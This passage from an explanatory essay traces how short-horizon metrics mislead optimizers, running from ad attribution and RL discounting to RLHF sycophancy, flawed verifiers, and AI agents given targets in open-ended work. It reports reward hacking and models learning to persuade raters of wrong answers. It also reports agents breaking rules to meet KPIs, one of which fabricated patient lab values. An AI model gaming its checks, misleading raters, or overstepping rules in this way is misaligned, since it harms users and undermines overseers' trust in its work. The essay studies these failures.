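| 7 days | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| 30 days | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 90 days | 2.0% | 2.9% |

A seven-day window makes the fast ad look more than three times as good as the slow one, even though the slow ad sells 50% more in total. The slow ad scores higher only if the window is about 33 days or longer. Each ad caused all of its sales in the table, so neither gets false credit.

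Prediction models can make the same mistake even if nobody sets a limit on credit. A model that predicts sales learns from past clicks, each labeled "sale" or "no sale." *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) points out that a click may be labeled "no sale" if the sale comes after the observation period. The model then learns to treat slow buyers as people who don't buy.

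Waiting longer for the labels would fix this, but the model would then learn from old data. *Real Negatives Matter*, by Gu, Sheng and colleagues at Alibaba (2021), describes systems that wait only a short time for a sale, or don't wait at all. *Follow the Prophet* (2021) describes one such system, in which every click immediately enters the training data as a "fake negative." If a sale follows, the system adds a second copy of the click, labeled as a sale.

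The second copies eventually bring the estimate close to the truth for an ad that has run for months, but a new ad has only recent clicks. After one week of steady clicks, about 0.3 percent of the slow ad's clicks in the example would have led to sales so far, compared with about 1.7 percent of the fast ad's. Software that stopped buying the slow ad at that point would be dropping its best ad, and the campaign might be over by the time most of the missing sales arrived.

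A better approach is to model the delay separately from the chance of a sale. As *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains, a click without a sale can mean that no sale is coming or that too little time has passed. If the average delay is $m$ days, the chance that someone who hasn't bought after $e$ days will still do so is

$$\frac{p\,e^{-e/m}}{1-p+p\,e^{-e/m}}$$

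where the base of each power is the usual constant 2.718 and the $e$ in the exponent is the number of days. After a week without a sale, this chance is 2.4 percent for the slow ad and about 1 in 54,000 for the fast one. A model that knows both delays would correctly treat the silence after the slow ad as very weak evidence.

The correction depends on the distribution of delays, and a short record shows only part of it. Two ads can have the same sales pattern in the first week and very different ones in the third month. The 2018 paper's model makes no assumption about the distribution's shape, and it predicted sales better on a real dataset than the version that assumes exponential delays.

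The slowest sales remain the hardest to learn about. *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2023) grouped sales by delay and compared an ordinary model with one trained on the correct final labels. The ordinary model fell further behind as the delay grew. But even the model with correct labels did worse on slow sales, which suggests that they are harder to predict for other reasons too. The paper's component for finding mislabeled sales also performed worst on the longest delays.

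### Discounting

In reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error to collect rewards, designers often build in a preference for early results. The software maximizes a discounted total,

$$r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2r_2+\cdots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward after $t$ steps and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 500 steps away keeps $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7 percent, of its weight. An action that gains one point now and loses 150 points 500 steps later still raises the total.

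If each step is a day, a discount factor of 0.99 makes a reward due in a year worth only 2.6 percent of its full value. People have good reasons to discount money, but they rarely do it this steeply. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a payment due in a year is worth about 95 percent of its face value.

Designers accept this partly because of noise. If every reward includes independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the undiscounted sum of 500 rewards has a standard deviation of about 22, while the discounted sum has one of only about 7. Discounting makes it easier to see which actions help, just as clicks make it easier to see which ads people like, and it has the same kind of drawback. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 would preserve 61 percent of the weight of a reward 500 steps away, but the software would need more experience to tell good actions from lucky ones.

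Unlike a seven-day window, a discount factor never cuts off late outcomes, so a large enough reward can still influence the result. But for an outcome such as whether a user is still around next year, the designers would have to make the reward enormous, and the few times it arrived would outweigh everything else the software had learned.

### Ads that teach people to ignore ads

An ad can also change how people respond to later ads. Adding ads to a search page usually brings in more revenue immediately, but people who keep clicking on poor ads may learn to ignore ads. Google's researchers call this *ads blindness*. They use *ads sightedness* for the opposite effect, when good ads make people more willing to click.

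Suppose a website shows more ads and its revenue immediately rises by 10 percent. Over the following months, visitors' willingness to click falls by 12 percent, along an exponential curve with a time scale of 60 days. After two weeks, when many tests end, revenue is still 7 percent higher than before the change. It drops below its old level after about 85 days and settles 3 percent lower. A system that launched every change with a good two-week result would keep adding ads.

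*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured such learning. Simply running a test for longer didn't work, because the immediate effect of a change in the ads hid the slower learned effect. The immediate effect was much larger, and it varied with the seasons and with other updates to the system.

The researchers instead gave one group of browsers, identified by cookies, a changed set of ads for about three months, while a control group kept the usual ads. Then they showed both groups the same ads, so any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what they had experienced before.

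This gave no results until the three months were over, so the researchers added a group that changed every day. Each morning they drew a new random sample from a large pool of browsers that otherwise got the usual ads, and showed it the changed ads for that day only. People in the daily sample and the long-term group saw the same ads that day, but only the long-term group had months of experience with them. The gap between the two groups measured how much the long-term group had learned so far.

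After each of ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, people's willingness to click moved toward a new level along a roughly exponential curve, at about the same learning rate each time. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) found that the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked determined whether that willingness rose or fell. Quality includes both the ad's relevance and the quality of the page it links to.

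In 2011 Google changed the formula that ranks its search ads to account for this long-term effect. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50 percent over two years, and the researchers report that both users and the business benefited.

People delete cookies, so a three-month study follows only the browsers whose cookies survive, which could bias the results. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that this bias would be unlikely to track ad quality so reliably. They also found larger effects from larger changes. The measured size of the effects could still be somewhat off, but together these two points make it hard to dismiss the learning itself as an artifact.

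In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) assigned almost 35 million listeners of the music service Pandora to nine groups and kept them there for 21 months. The highest group got more than twice as many ads as the lowest. Listeners who heard more ads spent fewer hours listening, and the effect was three times as large as a one-month test would have shown.

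More ads also led more people to pay for the ad-free version. In another Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months, *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* found that the effect on subscriptions settled within six months, while the effect on listening took over a year to settle. A company that checked its results after six months would have seen all the gain in subscribers but only part of the loss in listening.

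### How often the long run reverses the short run

At Pandora, the early result showed the correct direction of the effect but not its correct size. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop mostly agreed that this is the usual pattern and that early gains seldom become losses. Netflix researchers reviewed 200 experiments and found that launch decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95 percent of the time. Microsoft's researchers found no experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

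The exceptions tend to involve the quality of content. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe the first two of these cases, and Sigerson and colleagues add the third:

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking, including those against clickbait | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Lower activity after two years |
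| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in a comparison group after three months |
| Facebook limited notifications to relevant ones | Time spent fell | Time spent higher than in the control group after a year |

Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse for some users. These users put more effort into refining their searches to finish the same task, which would look like success if measured by the number of searches, but they gradually came back less often.

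Most of these experiments date from before 2023, and the newer ones, from 2025 and 2026, are less clear-cut. In *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026), revenue per user was 43 percent higher with the most ads than with the fewest. Conversions fell, and at the higher ad loads, use of the search feature declined modestly over time. A continued decline in use could eventually cancel the revenue gain, but the experiment doesn't show this.

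Simionato and Li (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects*, describe a reversal that both an early and a late check could miss. A change to a streaming service can raise engagement at first and have no effect on it later, yet lower total value because more users quit. A late check that covers only the remaining users, for example, can show normal engagement because the unhappy users have left.

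Low reversal rates are reassuring about a typical change, but two months is short compared with the two years at Facebook. Sigerson and colleagues also warn that companies usually stop experiments with very large effects early and save long ones for important changes, so the long experiments are not representative. But their participants thought published work exaggerates how common reversals are, because reversals make better stories.

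Optimization can also make a problem that is rare among proposed changes common among the ones a company adopts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed changes, like clickbait, raise engagement early but lower it later. Another 95 bring a lasting improvement, and the rest do nothing. A system that adopts every change with an early gain will adopt 145, and about a third of those will be harmful, compared with only 5 percent of the proposals.

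One workshop participant gave an example of how this could happen. A company notices that people who are active after 7 days are usually still active after 60, so it rewards changes that raise activity on day 7. Sending everyone a notification every seven days would raise that activity without giving anyone a reason to stay.

A recommender may also never gather the data it needs. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes return visits as "sparse, delayed, and only partially attributable to any recommendation." The researchers looked for behavior that preceded a lasting rise in activity among people who rarely used a platform. About 4 percent of these people had such a rise. Several shallow kinds of engagement were positively associated with it, but the association became negative once the researchers adjusted for how many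 items each person had seen. Saving items and engaging deeply with varied content remained positively associated with the rise. The data are observational, so they don't show that recommending such content would keep people on the platform.

An experiment on a short-video platform shows that data from a brief intervention can have a lasting effect. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign of videos in which celebrities urged people to go to bed. The platform ranked these videos higher for randomly chosen users between 1 and 5 a.m. Those users' late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and their overall use by 2.18 percent, and usage stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

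The short-run and long-run effects had the same sign here, but it was the opposite of what the platform intended. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. In their explanation, the campaign produced the missing data, and the recommender then showed those users more celebrity content. Changes in users' feeds after the campaign support this explanation, although the platform did not separately randomize whether the recommender could learn from the campaign.

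### Rewards for the steps along the way

Rewarding progress toward a rare or late outcome helps software learn faster, because the rewards come sooner and more often. For example, a shop can reward visits to its checkout page, and a programmer training software to play a game can award points for reaching a ladder that leads to the exit. But *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward of this kind can make the software stop at the intermediate step.

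The example has three states. In the common state, the agent earns nothing and has a small chance $\epsilon$ of reaching the intermediate state each time it tries. In the intermediate state, it loses one point per step and can either stay or move to the goal, where it earns a large reward $M$ and then returns to the common state.

Let $M$ be 100 and $\epsilon$ be 1 percent. An agent that always moves on needs about 102 steps per round and spends 100 of them waiting in the common state. It gains 100 points at the goal and loses one on the way, for an average of 0.97 points per step, which is the best possible result.

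Suppose the designers try to encourage progress by giving 5 points for each step spent in the intermediate state, a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal. An agent that keeps completing the task now averages $105/102$, or about 1.03 points per step, while one that stays in the intermediate state gets 5. An agent that maximizes reward therefore stays there forever. By the designers' real standard it loses a point at every step, which is the worst result the example allows. Any intermediate reward above 0.99 points per step has this effect.

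Such a reward can arise unintentionally. AI developers often train a *reward model*, which learns to score behavior from people's choices between examples. People tend to prefer a situation partly for what it will lead to, as when someone who dislikes vegetables chooses them to stay healthy. In the example, a person who judges each state by its prospects would rate the intermediate state 97 points and the goal 99 points above the common state. If the learned reward is a weighted average of the true reward and these ratings, a weight of just over 2 percent on the ratings is enough for the agent to stay.

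Marklund and colleagues prove that one common way of learning rewards can do much worse than this. If people choose between single steps according to where each step leads, but the training method assumes they are judging only the immediate reward, the learned reward equals the ratings, apart from a constant.

In a 2018 study of Atari games, an agent learned from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward gave it credit for reaching the top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely because completing the level would have ended the game and stopped any further reward. An AI therapist would have a similar incentive if it earned rewards when patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder resisted a compulsion for a minute. Resisting briefly is an early step in treatment, but a cured patient stops coming, so the therapist would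 earn more by repeating the first exercise than by finishing the treatment.

The theorem about slight errors covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. They expect trouble where the goal is hard to revisit and an intermediate step is easy to repeat but has little value in itself. The danger depends heavily on how long the agent must wait to leave the common state. If each attempt to leave succeeded half the time, the agent would stop there only if the intermediate reward exceeded 33 points, a third of the reward for the goal.

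## Language models trained on what can be checked

The Atari agent that stayed at the top of the ladder had learned its reward from people's judgments, and developers train language models in a similar way. A model like the one behind ChatGPT starts with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The developer then usually has it imitate examples of good answers. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, and the training software scores each one and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

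### Approval and automatic checks

Many of these scores come from human approval. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate answers or pick the better of two, a reward model learns to predict those judgments, and the language model is trained to raise the predicted rating. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a busy person thinks it is correct, and whether the reward model predicts a good rating. Training directly raises only the predicted rating.

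*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the rater with a program. For a math problem, the program can compare the final answer with a known one. For code, it runs *unit tests*, which call the code with particular inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. For a formal proof, a proof checker checks that each step follows from the ones before.

Each kind of score leaves out things people value, which are the unscored tasks in the multitask model. Someone who asks how to fix a leaking roof can tell within a minute whether the answer is clear and friendly, but won't know whether the advice works until the next storm. Unit tests check whether a function returns the right values, but not whether another programmer could understand it a year later or whether the project needed it. A proof checker will accept a valid proof of a theorem that nobody cares about.

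### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday. By Sunday night it was changing the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

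OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

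An example with invented numbers shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the model can give a candid reply or a flattering one. The primary signal gives the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering reply 0.6, while the thumbs data gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs data has a weight of 20 percent, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40 percent, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The model learns to flatter once the weight passes one third, even though neither signal has become less accurate.

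The thumbs data was probably not the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and added fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have caused the problem. OpenAI does not report any experiment that removed one change at a time.

OpenAI's tests before the release mostly gave good results, but none of the tests that could affect the launch measured sycophancy. A small group of trial users seemed to like the new model, judging by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Most of that evidence was the same kind of quick reaction used in the new reward signal, so it was unlikely to reveal what the signal didn't measure. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive user data,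 and later called that the wrong decision.

In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

### What happens to correctness when approval rises

OpenAI's account has no before-and-after measurements of how often the model was right. Wen and colleagues made such measurements on two much smaller models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. People judged each model's output from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which version had produced it.

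For the reading questions, 35 evaluators saw the passage, two possible answers and the model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which was right. For the programs, ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes and could run tests of their own. The researchers tried two reward models on the reading task, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one trained on general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. They knew the correct answers, so they could count how often people approved wrong ones:

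| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The reading model had learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to invent more believable evidence. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so carelessness doesn't explain their mistakes.

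For comparison, the researchers trained models on correctness. Those models became more accurate, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and people's tendency to approve wrong answers increased much less. This suggests that flaws in the approval-style rewards were responsible, not reinforcement learning in general.

Rewarding correct verdicts can have side effects too. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, who tried to reduce sycophancy by rewarding a model for correctly judging whether statements were true or false. Afterward, the model called 51.5 percent of true statements false, up from 38.5 percent. This change can still raise the reward if the model catches enough additional false statements, but a user who is right and asks the model to confirm it is more likely to be told they are wrong.

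These experiments measure whether answers are correct and whether people believe them, but not whether the answers help anyone later. A developer could test that by randomly giving users different versions of a model and checking on them after several months, much as Pandora did with different numbers of ads.

### When the check itself is wrong

Automatic checks avoid the problem of persuasive arguments, but the people who write them make mistakes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes one such mistake in a tool for evaluating AI coding agents. For one day, the tool included a score based on *recall*, the share of relevant material that an agent returns. An agent could get a perfect 1.0 by returning every file in the project.

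Suppose a repository has 1,000 files, of which five are relevant. An agent that returns four of those five and one irrelevant file has a recall of 0.8, so it loses to an agent that returns all 1,000. Jarmak withdrew the score the next day and made a measure called F1 the default. F1 combines recall with *precision*, the share of returned material that is relevant:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

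The careful agent scores 0.8 on F1, and the other scores about 0.01. Jarmak does not report that any agent exploited the original score, and warns that F1 may reward other tricks, such as returning too little.

A check doesn't have to prefer wrong answers in order to teach them. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 10 percent of the time, a wrong answer that passes the check 60 percent of the time, and a wrong answer that fails 30 percent of the time. Answers that pass score 1, and the others score 0. In a simple version of reinforcement learning, each round changes the chance $p_i$ of giving answer $i$ to

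$$p_i'=\frac{p_i\,e^{p_i(r_i-\bar r)}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{p_j(r_j-\bar r)}}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's score and $\bar r$ is the average score. The exponent contains $p_i$ because the model tries common answers more often, so training reinforces them more. After ten rounds, the share of answers that pass rises from 70 to 95 percent, while the share that are correct falls from 10 to 6 percent. The correct answer earned full marks every time, but the wrong one started out more common.

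*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which a flawed check has this effect and reports a language model whose reward rose while its correctness fell.

Better tests can substantially improve a model's performance. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) trained models on the same 4,889 programming tasks in two runs, one using the original tests and the other using stricter tests designed to reject known shortcuts. Only the reward differed. The run with stricter tests scored higher at every matched point in training. It scored 59.1 after 200 steps, while the other run had reached no more than 55.5 after 350.

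### Code that passes tests and code that people would accept

Even a good set of tests covers only part of what programmers want. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with human review. Both comparisons concern *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a software project. The project's maintainers decide whether to merge each one into the main code.

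In the earlier comparison, METR (2025) tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the original programmers' tests 38 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge.

Eleven of the 15 had already failed the tests, so only the other four show what the tests missed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other problems such as wordy or fragile code. One didn't work properly despite passing. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of the four acceptable, while the original programmers took an average of 1.3 hours to do one of the tasks from scratch. The reviewers weren't maintainers of the projects,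 and METR calls the time estimates very rough.

The later comparison, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), was much larger and used real maintainers. It drew on SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark that takes problems from open-source projects and grades solutions automatically with tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 problems, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

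The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided each acceptance rate by 68 percent, so that a model with a rate of 34 percent would score 50. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored about 24 points lower with maintainers than with the automatic grader (standard error 2.7), or about 35 points lower without the adjustment.

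Some rejected changes were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something elsewhere in the code or failed to fix the problem. Missing tests didn't count against the models, because METR had told the maintainers to ignore them.

The comparison with human programmers is uneven in other ways. Each model had one attempt, while people usually revise their work after feedback. The maintainers might also have recognized some of the human changes. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and suggests better instructions could solve many of the problems.

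*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the best system had scored 97 percent on the benchmark by September 2026. It also reports that OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February of that year because of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the problems or solutions during training. METR's rejection rates may not apply to newer models. But passing tests still doesn't guarantee good code. In Kadam's own experiments with current models, the strongest agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in a security benchmark.

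### Drift or missing skill

These rejection rates don't show why the code was poor. The model may once have written readable code and stopped because the tests didn't check for readability, which would be drift. It may never have learned to write readable code. Or, as METR suggests, it may be able to write acceptable code but need to be told what the project expects.

Language models wrote poor code before test-based rewards were common. Kadam cites an early experiment with GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant trained mainly to predict public code. Copilot wrote 1,689 programs in situations prone to serious security mistakes, and about 40 percent were vulnerable. Unit-test rewards can't have caused that, though they may have done little to reward safer code in later models.

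To distinguish drift from missing skill, researchers need to score the same model before and after training on something the reward leaves out, using the same tasks both times. It also helps to train a second copy with a reward that includes the missing quality. Suppose the quality is whether maintainers would accept the code:

| Before training | After training on tests only | After training on tests and quality | Explanation |
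|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 65% | The model drifted away from quality |
| 10% | 10% | 40% | The model lacked the skill, and tests alone didn't teach it |
| 40% | 45% | 60% | Quality improved, but the reward still neglected it |

Without the second copy, the last case would look like a complete success. If the first model wrote good code again as soon as someone asked for it, the training would have changed its habits without removing the skill.

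Comparing successive commercial models is a poor way to isolate the effect of training on tests, because a new version may differ in size, training data and rewards all at once. The results are also mixed. METR found that the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. Across 13 current models, Kadam found that maintainability and security improved with capability but efficiency did not. Kadam also cites an analysis by Sonar, which sells code-checking software, in which a newer model passed more tests but had more severe bugs. These results are evidence against a general decline in the qualities that tests don't measure.

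Few experiments have the right design. Of the 628 studies of code quality that Kadam reviewed, only 70 measured any quality besides the one targeted for improvement.

Wen and colleagues' programming experiment is one of the clearest examples of drift. They rewarded a model when its program passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They designed the experiment to imitate human approval, but it also shows what a weak automatic check can do. Before training, the model tended to divide its programs into small, named functions. Afterward, its incorrect programs had fewer of these functions and more tangled logic. Nobody read the programs during training, so the reward couldn't have favored confusing code for fooling readers. The tangled logic was probably a by-product of learning to pass simple tests. The researchers measured this change only in incorrect programs, so they didn't establish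 that the model's correct programs also became harder to read.

Models can also drift the other way, from working code toward code that only looks clean. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used software that searches code for security and maintenance problems. When they rewarded a model only for code with no detected problems, it learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments. The researchers then averaged this score with the share of unit tests passed. Under that reward, an empty program that runs without errors gets 0.5, the same as a program that passes every test but has one detected problem. Only a program that passes every test and has no detected problems gets 1. In most of their comparisons, models trained this way did better on function and quality together than models trained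 with other methods.

Test-based training may affect more than readability. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, lists side effects that can accompany higher scores. Models may become less likely to decline questions they can't answer, less accurate about their own confidence, and worse at following instructions. The paper also discusses the unsettled question of whether this training teaches new reasoning skills or mainly makes a model more likely to use the ones it has. If it mostly does the latter, rewarding correct answers would do little to give a model skills it lacks.

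An unrewarded quality can also improve. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) studies models that write out their reasoning before answering but are rewarded only for the final answer. The researchers measured whether the written reasoning affected the answer and whether someone else could reach the same answer by following it. Rewarding only the answer did not reliably produce either quality. But when they first trained a model to imitate a small set of well-reasoned examples, both qualities rose substantially, and rose further during the answer-only training that followed.

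The model seems to have lacked skill at first, since a few good examples supplied much of what the reward had not. The further improvement may have occurred because good reasoning helped the model reach correct answers, in which case the reward reinforced good reasoning indirectly. On tasks where the written reasoning ended up mattering little, models trained without any reasoning gained about as much accuracy, so the reward did little to encourage good reasoning on those tasks.

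Whether readable code benefits in the same way probably depends on the task. A clear structure may help a model finish a large program that it has to revise many times, but it does little for a ten-line function that the model writes once. None of these experiments had maintainers review a model's code both before and after test-based training, so METR's rejections could reflect either drift or missing skill. Finding reviewers for that comparison is the easier part, since METR's later study needed only four maintainers. It also requires a copy of the model from just before that training, which companies rarely release.

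## AI agents given a metric in open-ended work

Companies also give AI agents jobs that, unlike a programming task with tests, have no clear end. In *open-ended deployment*, an agent uses many tools on a long task, such as running a shop or an advertising account for a month. Its instructions name a goal, and people judge the result by a few numbers. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) describes how reward hacking can arise here without further training, when the instructions leave out part of what the user wants and the easiest plan that satisfies them is one the user would have rejected.

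Technically's *I Let Claude Code Autonomously Run Ads for a Month* (2026) describes a marketing consultant who gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, $1,500 and control of a Meta Ads account. He wanted qualified subscribers for a marketing newsletter, ideally at less than $2.50 per *lead* (a person who signs up). Each day the agent started a new session, read its notes from earlier days, collected the latest figures and decided which ads to create, pause or expand.

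On day 12 one ad was bringing in leads at $1.29 each, and the agent raised the daily budget from $50 to $60. It had tools that could show who was signing up but didn't use them until day 16. Some of the leads turned out to be cleaning companies and recruitment agencies, which would never become customers. The agent then wrote itself a rule that an ad was too general if the owner of a local pizza shop would want to click it. The month ended with 243 leads at $6.14 each, so the agent missed its cost target as well.

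The account is unclear about who noticed the bad leads. According to it, the agent ran without human decisions for the first 21 days, but the consultant also writes that he "forced the issue" on day 16. There was also only one run, with nothing to compare it to. An agent asked just to find good subscribers, with no target cost, might have been equally slow to check.

### How a metric reaches an agent

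Claude's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, did not change during the trial. Bidding software drifts because each result changes the estimates behind its next bid. When an agent's weights are fixed, a metric has to influence its decisions some other way.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) includes the proposition that an agent's best action is the same under two incentive schemes if both give it the same available actions and payoffs. Su calls this result trivial but useful for telling real incentives from nominal ones. A bonus recorded in a ledger that the agent never reads, or a budget it can't spend, has no effect on what the agent does.

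A metric can influence an agent's decisions in four ways, one of which is through earlier training. Developers reward models for winning approval and passing checks, so a model may already tend to pursue any metric named in its instructions. A company can also train a model on the company's own metric. *DARA* (2026), for example, uses reinforcement learning to tune language models that allocate advertising budgets.

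Feedback that an agent reads while it works, such as a dashboard, can also make it drift toward what is measured. The feedback doesn't change the model's weights, but it becomes part of the input that shapes the model's output. If a dashboard shows the cost of each sales lead but not who the leads are, it prompts the agent every day to consider cost but not quality.

Notes carry the effect from one session to the next. An agent that writes "whiteboard ads work" after a lucky day will read that the next morning as an established fact. Notes can also preserve corrections. On day 20 of the newsletter trial, the cost per lead seemed to fall to $2.26, but Meta had credited some leads to the wrong day or ad. The agent then made a rule to rely on seven-day averages.

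Finally, selecting agents or prompts by a metric can change how the agents behave overall, even if no agent learns anything and nobody decides on the change. Suppose a company runs 100 shop agents with slightly different prompts, and 20 of them refuse all refunds. Refusing adds $300 to an agent's monthly profit on average, and each agent's profit also varies randomly, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of $300. The company keeps the 20 most profitable prompts and makes five copies of each. The share of agents that refuse refunds rises from 20 percent to about 46 percent, and after another round to about 79 percent.

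In 240 runs with two models and 60 personal-assistant tasks, Su also found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often the agents succeeded ($p=0.62$). Changing the computing resources they could use raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60 to 100 percent, at 4.8 times the cost. But a program could check the results of these tasks, and the test measured success, not the agents' methods. A target in a prompt might still change which rules an agent breaks, even if it does little to improve the agent's ability.

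### Targets that conflict with rules

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models in simulated economic jobs such as managing investments and setting wages. In about a third of the 828 test cases, the agent had a performance objective and nobody asked it to break a rule. The models still broke a rule in 10 to 30 percent of the cases where they acted. In one investment test, two models exceeded the limit on a single holding more than 90 percent of the time when they had only a return target. All eight models refused when a user asked them outright to exceed it. Models may recognize a request to break a rule more easily than a goal that requires breaking it.

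In a longer test, agents worked for 30 periods and remembered the earlier ones. One group's target became harder after every ten periods, while a control group's stayed the same. No investment agent broke the limit during the first ten periods. The harder target then exceeded what any permitted trade could reach, and that group's average violation rate jumped to 87.5 percent. The control group never broke the limit.

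Other jobs gave different results. In the wage-setting job, the last target was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. At that target, five of the eight models paid illegal wages at least some of the time. In a job setting prices on an online platform, the harder targets made no difference for seven of the eight models.

Only the target differed between the groups, so the harder target must have caused the extra violations. But an agent in this position has to miss the target, break the rule or do nothing, and the violation rate excludes periods in which it did nothing. A model that usually declined to trade could therefore have a high violation rate. The sudden jump is also weak evidence about slow drift, because the target changed in jumps.

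*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 tasks, each with a key performance indicator (KPI), a number an organization uses to judge success. In one task, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file had a lab result below the eligibility cutoff. An agent based on MiniMax-M2.7 decided, with no evidence, that the other 25 results were probably data entry errors, and replaced them with values that qualified.

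The share of runs with a serious violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20. Each task had one version that ordered the agent to achieve the outcome and another that only described the outcome as desirable. Among the pairs in which both runs were valid, agents committed violations in 34 percent of runs with the order and 29 percent of runs with the softer wording. Both versions mentioned the KPI, so the comparison doesn't show how the agents would have behaved without one.

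When later asked to judge their own runs, every model that had committed violations called most of them unethical, so ignorance of the rules explains few of these violations. Models manipulated data in 67 percent of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in only 4.5 percent when doing almost the same job for a grant renewal. Four language models did all the scoring, with no human check, though at least three of them agreed on 96.5 percent of runs.

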